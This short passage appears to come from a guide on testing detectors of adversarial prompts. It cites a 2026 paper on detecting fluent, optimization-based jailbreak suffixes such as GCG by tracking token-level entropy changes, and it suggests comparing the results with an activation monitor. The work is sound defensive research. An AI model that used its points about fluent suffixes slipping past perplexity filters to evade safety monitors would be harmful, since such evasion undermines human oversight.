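The test should also include suffixes that read like normal text, because newer attacks can produce them. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) offers a useful example. It compares 1,012 prompts from five attacks, including GCG and several that produce fluent text, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The paper's detector uses an output signal, the model's uncertainty about each next token, and reached an AUROC of 0.88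 on Llama-2-7B. Running an activation monitor on the same prompts would show whether it detects more than strange text.
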